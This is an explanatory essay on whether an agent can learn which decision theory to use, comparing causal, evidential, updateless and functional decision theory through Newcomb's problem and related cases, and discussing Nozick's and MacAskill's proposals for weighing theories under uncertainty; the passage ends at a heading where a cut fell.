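# Can an agent learn from experience which decision theory to use?

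## The rival decision theories and what learning between them could mean

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person or anything else that can deliberate and act) should choose without knowing for certain what the outcome will be. Most decision theorists agree on the core of an answer, which is that the agent should take the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a utility (a number for how much it wants that outcome) and a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), multiplies the two for each outcome, and adds the products.

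Rival decision theories disagree about which credences to use when calculating an act's expected utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), weights outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state of the world. That works only if the states are independent of what the agent does. Suppose a student lists "I pass" and "I fail" as the states, and studying is less fun in both. By Savage's calculation she should never study, which is absurd because studying changes her chance of passing. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains that the two oldest rivals disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires that the act carry no information about the state, while causal decision theory (CDT) requires only that the act have no influence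 on it. The two theories can therefore disagree when an act carries information about something it cannot influence.

A person unsure which decision theory is right might hope to find out by trying them and looking at the results. Whether this makes sense depends on what the theories disagree about and what would count as finding out.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A clear one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyses a version in which her past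 predictions were right 99% of the time. She has left by the time the agent chooses. The agent knows all this and wants only money, so dollars can stand in for utility.

Under EDT the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. Write a for an act, x for whatever the agent has observed, o for an outcome and U(o) for its utility:

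EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a, x) is the agent's credence in outcome o given act a and observation x. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

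Under CDT the agent chooses the act that it expects to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect:

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It means setting the act to a from outside, which changes only what the act causes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the credence p that it is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better whatever p is.

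The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares several formulations of CDT. David Lewis's uses complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's present act, rather than the "do" operator, and weights each by the agent's credence in it. In Newcomb's problem these amount to "the box is full whichever I choose" and "the box is empty whichever I choose", and two-boxing pays more under both.

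Schwarz illustrates the argument for taking both boxes with an imagined friend who helped to prepare them and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. She will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or without having the friend. One-boxers point instead to past players, among whom those who took one box nearly always left with a million. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

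### Choosing a policy before looking

EDT and CDT both evaluate acts in light of what the agent has observed. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent instead follows a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent may observe. It follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even after an observation that makes some other act look better.

Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. Every program that calls the same algorithm on the same input gets the same output, and a good predictor in effect contains such a program. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a later form of the calculation. Before receiving any input, the algorithm computes the expected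 utility of every possible policy f and selects the best one, f*. When it observes x, it returns f*(x).

UDT: V(f) = Σ P(o | f) · U(o)

No x appears in the sum. Dai's original version dropped the observation but still compared single acts, and he later found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks it to choose $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side of the coin would have answered differently. An agent that compares single acts has reason to say "$10" if it expects its counterpart to say "$10", whereas one that ranks whole policies will choose to say "$20" whichever side it sees.

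In the ordinary Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe, so policies and acts coincide, and the UDT agent one-boxes for the same $990,000 against $11,000 as the EDT agent. To separate the two, make both boxes transparent. The predictor now puts the million in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. There are four policies:

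| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected winnings, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take both | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take both | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

A UDT agent follows the top row. It sees a million dollars and a thousand dollars, and takes only the million. An EDT agent takes both, because one-boxing attracted it as evidence that the million was there, and now it can see the million. A CDT agent takes both for its usual reason. The predictor foresees this, so both agents nearly always find the second box empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that either agent would accept a precommitment if someone offered it before the prediction. Committing to leave the $1,000 beside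 a full box would raise the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. The UDT agent acts as though it had made this commitment.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds this sort of advice insane. He notes that an agent does better by taking both boxes whether it sees a million in the box or nothing. He grants that agents disposed to one-box may come out ahead if one also counts which boxes they get to face.

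His target there is functional decision theory (FDT), the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure:

FDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) · U(o)

An FDT agent imagines changing the answer its procedure gives to the input x, not just the movement of its hand, so a competent predictor's forecast changes too. FDT is an updateless theory, and it agrees with UDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem. The two differ in how the agent works out what would follow from a choice. FDT uses a graph of causal and logical dependencies, whereas Dai, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, would rather condition as EDT does, using a probability distribution that also represents uncertainty about logical facts.

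### The twin and the lesion

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates. FDT and UDT agents cooperate because the same decision procedure produces both choices. Choosing policies in advance is not enough to make an agent cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT that one-boxes in both forms of Newcomb's problem but still defects against its twin.

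The resemblance can be much weaker than that. Schwarz describes two prisoners who are 80% likely to make the same choice. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. An EDT agent expects to serve 2.4 years if it stays silent and 4 if it confesses, so it stays silent.

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer, and the agent cannot tell whether she has it. In Schwarz's version, which replaces the lesion with a gene, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, cancer takes away 10, and her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Under EDT, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Under CDT, smoking is better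 by 1 whether or not she gets cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares side with CDT here because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of how the agent reasons. Defenders of EDT answer that the agent would feel the condition as a craving. Once she has noticed the craving, lighting a cigarette tells her nothing more about her health, so under EDT she can smoke too. This reply is called the tickle defence.

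| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Transparent version, million visible | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain, unless the tickle defence works | smoke |

UDT agrees with FDT in the first three rows. It probably agrees in the fourth too, but neither theory is defined fully enough for an exact comparison.

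### Why everyday experience rarely separates them

The student from the earlier example might be 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The EDT formula uses these figures directly. The CDT formula uses them too, because studying is correlated with passing only through its effect on whether she passes. More generally, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT, CDT and FDT assign an act the same expected utility when everything correlated with the act is correlated with it because the act causes it.

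A UDT agent can also act as if it learns, even though it never explicitly updates its beliefs. Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to answer 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. An agent that updated its beliefs in the textbook way would give the same answers.

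Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, since the two theories recommend the same choices in normal circumstances. The payoffs of familiar decisions cannot settle it either, because someone who has done well for forty years by following CDT has nearly always done what EDT recommends too.

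Philosophers disagree about how often the exceptions occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realistic Newcomb problems plentiful, and cites medical cases and prisoner's dilemmas between people who expect to think alike. Schwarz holds that the original version, with its boxes and predictor, practically never arises in a world like ours. Both claims can be true, because loose correlations between similar people are common while predictors that are 99% accurate are rare. But in the medical cases the tickle defence may bring EDT back into agreement with CDT, so a person should not count on many informative trials. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such problems more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect the systems' code.

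### What the agent might learn

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb-like problems, which are choices whose outcomes depend on a prediction of the choice, or on something else that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. "Learning which decision theory to use" could then describe several quite different changes in the agent.

Learning could mean that the agent changes its credence that a theory is correct. It might begin with 0.6 in CDT and 0.4 in EDT, weight each theory's recommendations by these credences, and revise them as results come in. Revising them is hard because evidence normally favours the hypothesis that made it more probable, and CDT and EDT don't make different predictions about the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Adherents of both theories expect one-boxers to leave with a million, but they disagree about whether one-boxing is rational.

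Learning could also mean a change of habit. If an agent simply repeats whatever actions have been rewarded, its choices may eventually match those of, for example, an EDT agent, even if it has never considered whether EDT is true.

The agent might also improve its model of how the world responds to it, for instance by learning how often the opaque box is full when it one-boxes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, awkwardly, the two theories call for different data. An agent using EDT needs only to observe similar agents facing the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. An agent using CDT would ideally have data from a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

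An invented example shows how widely the two kinds of data can differ. Suppose half of a large crowd of players are one-boxers and half are two-boxers, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group. When the players choose for themselves, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Now suppose the outsider steps in after the predictor has gone and assigns the acts by coin toss. About half the opaque boxes are full in each group, so the players told to take one box average $500,000 and those told to take both average $501,000. All four averages are correct, and an agent could know them exactly and still not know whether to one-box.

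For an updateless version of CDT, the outsider would have to randomly assign whole decision rules instead of single acts. Nobody can yet describe the right experiment for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering logical dependences from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### The act not taken

Another difficulty for an agent learning from its own results is that it sees a result only for the act it takes. Suppose it one-boxes on Monday and finds $1,000,000. A CDT agent would say that two-boxing on that occasion would have yielded $1,001,000, since the million was already in the box. An FDT agent would say that it would most likely have yielded $1,000, since the predictor would very probably have foreseen it. An EDT agent can choose without settling what two-boxing would have yielded, since its formula depends only on what each act indicates. The learner can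 find out what was in the boxes and why, but it can't observe what two-boxing would have yielded.

Playing Newcomb's problem again does not show the agent what the other act would have paid the first time. If the agent one-boxes on Monday, then two-boxes on Tuesday and gets $1,000, that payoff depends on Tuesday's prediction. Learners ordinarily get around this by treating separate occasions as alike except for the act. But with a good predictor, the contents of the opaque box differ too, because it tends to be full when the agent one-boxes and empty when it two-boxes. If the agent takes Tuesday's $1,000 as what two-boxing would have paid on Monday, it lets the contents vary with the act. If it corrects for the contents, it holds them fixed. CDT and its rivals disagree about which of these is right, and the agent cannot tell from the payoffs.

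An updateless agent lacks even more of the evidence it would need, because part of its policy's value lies in situations it is not in. When it leaves $1,000 beside a visible million, the only effect of the act it can observe is that it has $1,000 less than it could have had. The policy's benefit is that the million was there at all. To observe that benefit, the agent would have to see what the same box would have held on the same day if the predictor had examined an agent with a different policy.

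## Dividing credence among decision theories and acting on the mixture

An agent that cannot tell from its payoffs which decision theory is right still has to make decisions. It could act only on the theory it finds most plausible, or it could take into account every theory it takes seriously, giving more weight to those it finds more plausible.

### Nozick's weights

Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy, came to think that decisions should give weight to both CDT and EDT. Students in one of his seminars had asked how anyone could be certain of either theory when the arguments on both sides were so strong. He gave his answer in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures from 1991 that became the opening chapters of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

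Nozick's evidence was how people's choices change with the amount in the clear box. The argument for two-boxing applies equally when the clear box holds $1, yet few people would take both boxes for the extra dollar. Under EDT, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent should one-box whenever the clear box holds less than $980,000. Few people would feel comfortable leaving $900,000 behind for that reason. Nozick concluded that nobody fully trusts the reasoning they follow in the original problem.

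He proposed that an agent choose the act with the highest "decision-value":

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

CEU(A) and EEU(A) are the expected utilities of act A under CDT and EDT, and Wc and We are the weights the agent gives them. If neither weight is zero, the agent will switch from taking one box to taking both when the amount in the clear box gets large enough.

Nozick says that the weights measure the "legitimate force" of each principle, not the agent's uncertainty, although he first introduces them as degrees of confidence. On this view, CDT and EDT both capture real reasons for acting, so even someone with no doubts about decision theory would still weigh the two.

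Nozick accepts an unwelcome consequence of this view. Suppose that a gene disposes people both to a certain career and to a terrible disease. In 1969 he thought it absurd to avoid the career for that reason, since doing so cannot change one's genes. But if We, the weight on evidential expected utility, is above zero, the fact that choosing the career is a sign of having the gene counts against choosing it, if only a little. Nozick also allows a third term for what an act symbolises, and weights that differ from one kind of decision to another. He has no theory of how large any of the weights should be.

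### MacAskill's credences

The philosopher William MacAskill does treat the weights as credences. He developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and published it in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016).

The thesis starts with the example of a doctor whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill a patient with the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure him either way. The doctor should give the third drug, even though she knows it is not the best one for whichever condition he has. MacAskill argues that someone unsure which theory of right action is correct is in a similar position, and should also avoid risking everything on one possibility.

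His general rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strongly that theory favours it, measured on a numerical scale. When the theories are decision theories, this is the act's expected utility as each theory calculates it. The agent multiplies each figure by its credence in the theory and adds up the results:

MEV(A) = Σ P(D) · V_D(A)

The sum runs over the decision theories D, and MEV stands for "meta expected value".

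Take Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and K dollars in the clear box. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth K + $10,000, so one-boxing is better by $980,000 − K. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by K. An agent with credence e in EDT and 1 − e in CDT should therefore one-box if

e × (980,000 − K) > (1 − e) × K

which simplifies to e > K / 980,000.

| In the clear box | Credence in EDT above which the agent one-boxes |
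|---|---|
| $1 | about one in a million |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | 92% |
| $979,000 | 99.9% |

Someone who is 99% sure of CDT should take one box in the original problem, but both boxes if the clear one holds $100,000. That would explain the shifting intuitions Nozick noticed, since people with some credence in each theory will lean towards whichever one makes the choice more important.

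When the weights are credences, MacAskill's sum is the same as Nozick's. MacAskill objects that Nozick leaves too much unexplained, such as why the weights have the values they do and why the two quantities should be added together. If the weights are credences, both can be explained in the same way as in any expected-value calculation.

MacAskill also offers a problem with four boxes, which combines two smaller ones. In both, the predictor is never wrong.

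- A clear box holds a stick of gum. An opaque box holds the means to save a million children if the predictor expected the agent to leave the gum.
- Another clear box holds the means to save a million children. Another opaque box holds the same, plus a stick of gum, if the predictor expected the agent to leave that clear box.

MacAskill finds it obvious that the agent should leave the gum and take the clear box that would save a million children. Under EDT the agent should leave both clear boxes, and under CDT it should take both. Like the doctor's third drug, the sensible choice is one the agent knows is wrong under either theory. MacAskill thinks Nozick misdescribes this, because on Nozick's view the mixed choice is simply right and there is no sense in which the agent ought to have chosen differently. Someone who already agreed with Nozick could readily accept that, so the unexplained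 weights seem to me the more serious complaint.

### Reasons to hedge

The ends of the table give another argument for mixing. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, consider an agent with 90% credence in EDT who finds $980,000 in the clear box. The two choices are worth the same under EDT, but two-boxing is $980,000 better under CDT, so the agent has a reason to take both boxes. If the clear box is empty, the choices are worth the same under CDT, but one-boxing is $980,000 better under EDT, so even an agent with 90% credence in CDT should take one box. An agent that followed only the theory it favoured would be indifferent in both cases.

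They also imagine a $5 book, sent back from the year 10,000, that proves which decision theory is correct. Under EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is $5 worse than one-boxing without it, and under CDT the same is true of two-boxing. An agent that merely followed the correct theory, whichever it was, would therefore never buy the book, yet refusing it seems reckless when a lot is at stake.

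An agent can use the mixture to work out how much to pay for the book. Suppose it is evenly split between the theories and the clear box holds $900,000. Without the book, it should take both boxes. The book would change its choice only if it proved EDT correct, in which case one-boxing would be better by $80,000. Since the agent thinks this is 50% likely, it should pay up to $40,000 for the book.

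### Doubts about the theory or doubts about the boxes

Intuitions that shift with the stakes might instead come from doubt about how the boxes work, which a person can have while being certain of CDT. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, say they would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no influence on the contents, but would have reason to take only one if they could not rule out such influence.

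In Newcomb's problem the two kinds of doubt lead to the same choices. Let q be a CDT agent's credence that its choice determines the contents with 99% reliability. If it does, CDT gives the same values as EDT, so the agent should one-box when q is above K / 980,000. This is the table's formula with q in place of e. MacAskill and his co-authors report that people in their own experiment one-boxed more often when the stakes under EDT were higher. Either kind of doubt could produce that result.

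Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed FDT, raised a related objection when MacAskill described his idea on the forum LessWrong in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (2013). Yudkowsky suggested that people take both boxes when the clear box would save a million children because they cannot quite believe in a perfect predictor. Even a small doubt is enough to make EDT favour two-boxing in this case. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, one-boxing saves an expected 990,000 children under EDT and two-boxing saves 1,010,000.

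MacAskill replies that his judgements stay the same when ten thousand children's lives replace each stick of gum. This helps less than it might seem to, because a CDT agent would still give up the ten thousand if it had more than 1% credence that its choice determined what was in the opaque box. In the other case, an EDT agent would still take both boxes unless it thought the predictor was more than 99.5% accurate. Few people can imagine a magical predictor vividly enough to remove doubts of this size.

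A randomised trial could remove an agent's doubt about whether its choice influences what is in the boxes, since that is an ordinary matter of fact, but it would leave the agent's credences in CDT and EDT unchanged.

### The Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button

MacAskill's better evidence comes from comparing cases with less extreme stakes. He defines the relative stakes as the amount by which the better act beats the worse one under EDT, divided by the corresponding amount under CDT. When this ratio is r and the theories disagree, the agent should follow EDT if its credence in EDT is above 1/(r + 1).

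In the smoking lesion problem, most people think the agent should smoke, as CDT recommends. MacAskill estimates the stakes by supposing that smoking could actually move a would-be smoker into the high-risk group for cancer, and asking how large a chance of this she would accept for the pleasure of smoking. He guesses about 10%, which makes the ratio of the stakes about 10 to 1. An agent would then need more than 9% credence in EDT to abstain.

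The Psychopath Button, which the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, supports the opposite conclusion. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, and he is almost certain that he is not one. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Most people think he should not press the button.

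This is awkward for CDT, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Let a world without psychopaths be worth 1 to Paul, his own death −500, and doing nothing 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1% now, but would be 95% if he pressed. CDT uses his present credence, because pressing would not turn him into a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500, or about 0.5, which is better than doing nothing. Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 500, or about −475. The loss under EDT is about 950 times the gain under CDT, so a credence of just over 0.1% in EDT is enough for the mixture to favor not pressing.

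MacAskill puts the ratio in the original Newcomb's problem at about 99 to 1 for himself. This is lower than the dollar amounts suggest, because a second half-million would mean less to him than the first. The threshold is then 1%, so someone with 5% credence in EDT would smoke, take one box and refuse to press the button. Many people find all three choices attractive, though neither theory recommends them all.

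If this explanation is right, changing the stakes should reverse the judgements. MacAskill imagines a lesion that makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and feels only a slight whim to smoke. MacAskill thinks she should not, though he reports that some defenders of CDT don't share this intuition. In his other case, it is 1890, Paul has a few hours to live, and there are exactly two psychopaths in the world: the infant Hitler and someone who may be Paul himself. MacAskill's intuition is that Paul should now press the button.

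### Why MacAskill thinks this favours CDT

MacAskill thinks the argument for taking EDT seriously weakens the case for EDT, because it implies that people need only a little credence in EDT to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who is 98% sure of CDT can still have the intuition that they should take one box.

A fairer test would make the stakes equal by putting $10 in the clear box and possibly $20 in the opaque one, with a perfect predictor. One-boxing is then better by $10 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $10 under CDT. MacAskill, who used to call himself a committed one-boxer, feels almost no inclination to one-box here. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the clear one, which by his formula corresponds to about 5% credence in EDT. Anyone who would happily take only the opaque box for $20 can use the same method to reach the opposite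 conclusion.

MacAskill's other argument concerns the best-known point in favour of EDT, that one-boxers predictably end up richer. He describes a case in which an evidential way of mixing theories predictably does worse. Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. One-boxing would save about 2 million lives under either theory. Two-boxing would save about 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT, since she is almost sure that the opaque box is full. Unusually, she treats what typical people do in Newcomb's problem as evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical, so two-boxing would raise her credence in CDT to 60%.

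If Sophie mixes the theories using her present credences, two-boxing scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million and she takes one box. If she uses the credences she would have after each act, as an evidential mixer would, two-boxing scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million and she takes both, so she can expect to save fewer lives. MacAskill infers that theories should be mixed in the causal way, and that this lends some support to CDT. The support is modest, since it depends on Sophie having a very odd belief and on the assumption that the right way to mix theories resembles the right theory.

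### The evidentialist's wager

Seven years after the thesis, MacAskill and four co-authors used the same method to argue for acting on EDT. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the clear box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives under EDT and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing.

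Suppose the agent has only 1% credence in EDT and hedges by maximising expected choiceworthiness. It will one-box only if the stakes are more than 99 times as high under EDT as under CDT. Here they are only 8.8 times as high, so it takes both boxes.

Now suppose that the agent is altruistic and cares about lives saved anywhere, by anyone. The universe is very large, and it may contain many other agents who reason in similar ways and face similar choices. If the agent one-boxes, that is evidence that they do too, and so evidence that more people are cured. Under EDT this counts in favour of one-boxing, so each correlated agent raises the stakes. The stakes under CDT don't change, because the agent's choice has no effect on what the others do.

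The correlation can be weak. Suppose the agent's one-boxing raises the probability that each of the others one-boxes by only one percentage point. Each of them then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, so raising the stakes from 8.8 to 99 takes 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues think this number is easily reached, and cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives. They conclude that an altruist should typically act in line with EDT even if she is much more confident of CDT. A selfish agent has no such reason, since it doesn't value other people's cures.

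### Opposed agents

Some of the other agents might be correlated with this one in unhelpful ways, tending to two-box when it one-boxes, or choosing as it does but wanting the opposite things. "The Evidentialist's Wager" illustrates the second case with an evil twin. The agent can secure $10,000 for a good charity from the clear box and perhaps $20,000 more from the opaque one. Its twin makes the same choice with half the money at stake and gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while under CDT they stay at $10,000.

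The authors reply that agents who reason alike probably choose alike, unless this agent has some reason to think it is special. They add that an exact balance between helpful and unhelpful correlations would be a striking coincidence. If the unhelpful correlations outweighed the helpful ones, the stakes under EDT would still be enormous, but EDT would recommend two-boxing.

The point about coincidence does little to support the wager by itself, because EDT uses the agent's expectations, and an agent with no idea which group is larger would expect the two to cancel out. The wager needs some positive reason, though not a strong one, to think that most similar reasoners are on the agent's side. If 10^16 agents are correlated with this one and it expects 50.001% of them to be on its side, the expected surplus is 200 billion, far more than 1,025.

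### Tiny credences

That sensitivity also makes many people suspicious of the wager. If huge stakes can outweigh 99% confidence in CDT, they might outweigh any level of confidence. MacAskill and his co-authors accept this for an infinite universe. One way to compare acts there is by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent, and by that method any credence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to work.

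Yudkowsky asked in the 2013 discussion whether the approach would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify paying him. An agent that mixes theories might pay because one theory in the mixture recommended it. MacAskill answered that every attempt to account for this kind of uncertainty faces the problem. He said that if the solution for a single theory is to cap utility, the mixture should have a cap too.

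But a limit would also weaken the wager for agents who find EDT barely credible. Once the value of saving lives approaches its ceiling, additional correlated agents hardly raise the stakes. An agent with 1% credence in EDT needs a ratio of stakes of only 99 to 1, which a high ceiling would allow, but an agent with a credence of one in a trillion might never reach the ratio it needs.

### A common scale

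Comparing stakes across theories requires a shared scale, and finding one is a notorious difficulty in ethics. Someone torn between a theory that counts lives and a theory that forbids killing may wonder whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Neither theory provides a way to weigh five deaths against one broken prohibition.

CDT and EDT are easier to compare because they disagree about probabilities, not about how good the outcomes are. A saved life can have the same utility in both calculations. For cases where the utilities have to be constructed from the agent's preferences, MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which covers both theories, to construct the same utilities for both.

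A critic might say that this scale is biased towards EDT. The authors compare this with a known problem for total and average utilitarianism, which rank populations by their total and average welfare respectively. If the two views are scaled to agree in a world with one person, an extra unit of welfare for everyone in a world of a billion people counts a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, and the average view never has more at stake. In the evil twin case, however, the stakes are higher under CDT, so EDT does not always have the advantage.

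Still, the authors expect such cases to be rare, so on their scale the mixture will nearly always follow EDT when an altruist faces a choice of this kind. A defender of CDT who objects would need a different scale, one that values a saved life differently in the two theories even in everyday decisions, where their calculations are identical. It is hard to see what could justify that.

A more basic objection is that the agent should simply act on the theory it finds most likely, without hedging. MacAskill and his co-authors leave open whether this is right, partly because an agent unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about the rule for mixing them.

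### Updateless theories in the mixture

UDT is easy to include in the mixture for the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because it gives both acts the same values as EDT. An agent with 60% credence in CDT, 25% in EDT and 15% in UDT can treat the last two as a single 40% credence in favour of one-boxing. In the smoking lesion problem, the 15% in UDT would probably support smoking, as the 60% in CDT does. MacAskill had assumed in the forum discussion that UDT gets that case wrong, but Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that UDT is supposed to recommend smoking.

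Observations make the mixing formula hard to apply, because it needs a value for each act the agent can now perform, but UDT ranks whole policies. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, when the agent can see the million, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under CDT and EDT. Under UDT, the policy of leaving the $1,000 beside a full box beats the policy of always taking everything by $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010. If these figures go directly into the formula, an agent with just over 0.1% credence in UDT should leave the $1,000 behind.

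The figures probably do not belong in the same sum. The $1,000 is a difference in what the agent will receive given what it can see, whereas the $979,010 is an average that includes occasions on which the box is empty, and the agent knows that this is not one of them. If the updateless choice is instead valued given the visible million, it is worth $1,000 less than the alternative, and UDT no longer adds any support for it to the mixture.

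Mixing the theories at the level of policies doesn't help either. Before the prediction, a CDT or EDT agent would also want to commit to leaving the $1,000, so it would have little to hedge against. The theories disagree about whether to stick to the policy after seeing the million. An agent would settle that question in UDT's favour by scoring policies in advance, and against UDT by scoring acts afterwards.

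FDT looks more convenient than UDT because it assigns a number to each possible answer to a given input, and "The Evidentialist's Wager" says that its argument also works for agents unsure between CDT and FDT. That claim is reasonable for the cures in opaque boxes. When the input reveals what a box contains, FDT raises the same problem of scale as UDT. In the forum discussion, MacAskill classed UDT as a theory on a par with CDT and EDT. He thought there was probably an updateless way of mixing theories as well, but said he had not worked it through.

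### Where the credences come from

Nozick wanted experience to play a part. He imagined pills that would make people consistently follow either CDT or EDT. In a world full of Newcomb's problems with large prizes, taking the EDT pill would have better effects, so CDT would recommend it. In a world full of choices like the one about the career and the disease, EDT would recommend the CDT pill. He suggested that no principle may be best in every world, and that people could adjust their weights to fit their own. He did not say how. Because his weights are not credences, adjusting them would not amount to discovering that either theory was true.

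MacAskill's weights are credences, but they come from arguments, intuitions about cases and the fact that well-informed philosophers disagree. Even Sophie changes her mind because of what people choose, not what they win. An agent that follows his rule, takes one box and finds a million dollars in it uses the same formula for its next decision, and the formula doesn't specify whether the agent should change its credence in EDT.

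## Whether uncertainty about the rule leads to an endless regress

An agent can doubt MacAskill's way of combining decision theories just as it can doubt CDT or EDT. Suppose it has 80% credence in CDT and 20% in EDT, and the clear box in Newcomb's problem holds $100,000. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, it takes one box, because its credence in EDT is above the threshold of about 10%. But some philosophers defend My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most probable, and under that rule the agent takes both boxes. If it is unsure which of these rules is right, it needs a further rule for combining them. It may be unsure of that rule too, and so on without end.

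A commenter on a LessWrong post by MacAskill pointed out that this regress does not arise for Nozick's theory, because its weights do not represent uncertainty. But someone who is unsure whether Nozick is right faces the regress again.

One might worry about a regress for two reasons. The first concerns guidance, since an agent that has to settle every question about rules before acting will never act. The second concerns justification, since even an agent that does act relies on some rule it has no good reason to trust over the alternatives.

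### Acting in spite of doubt

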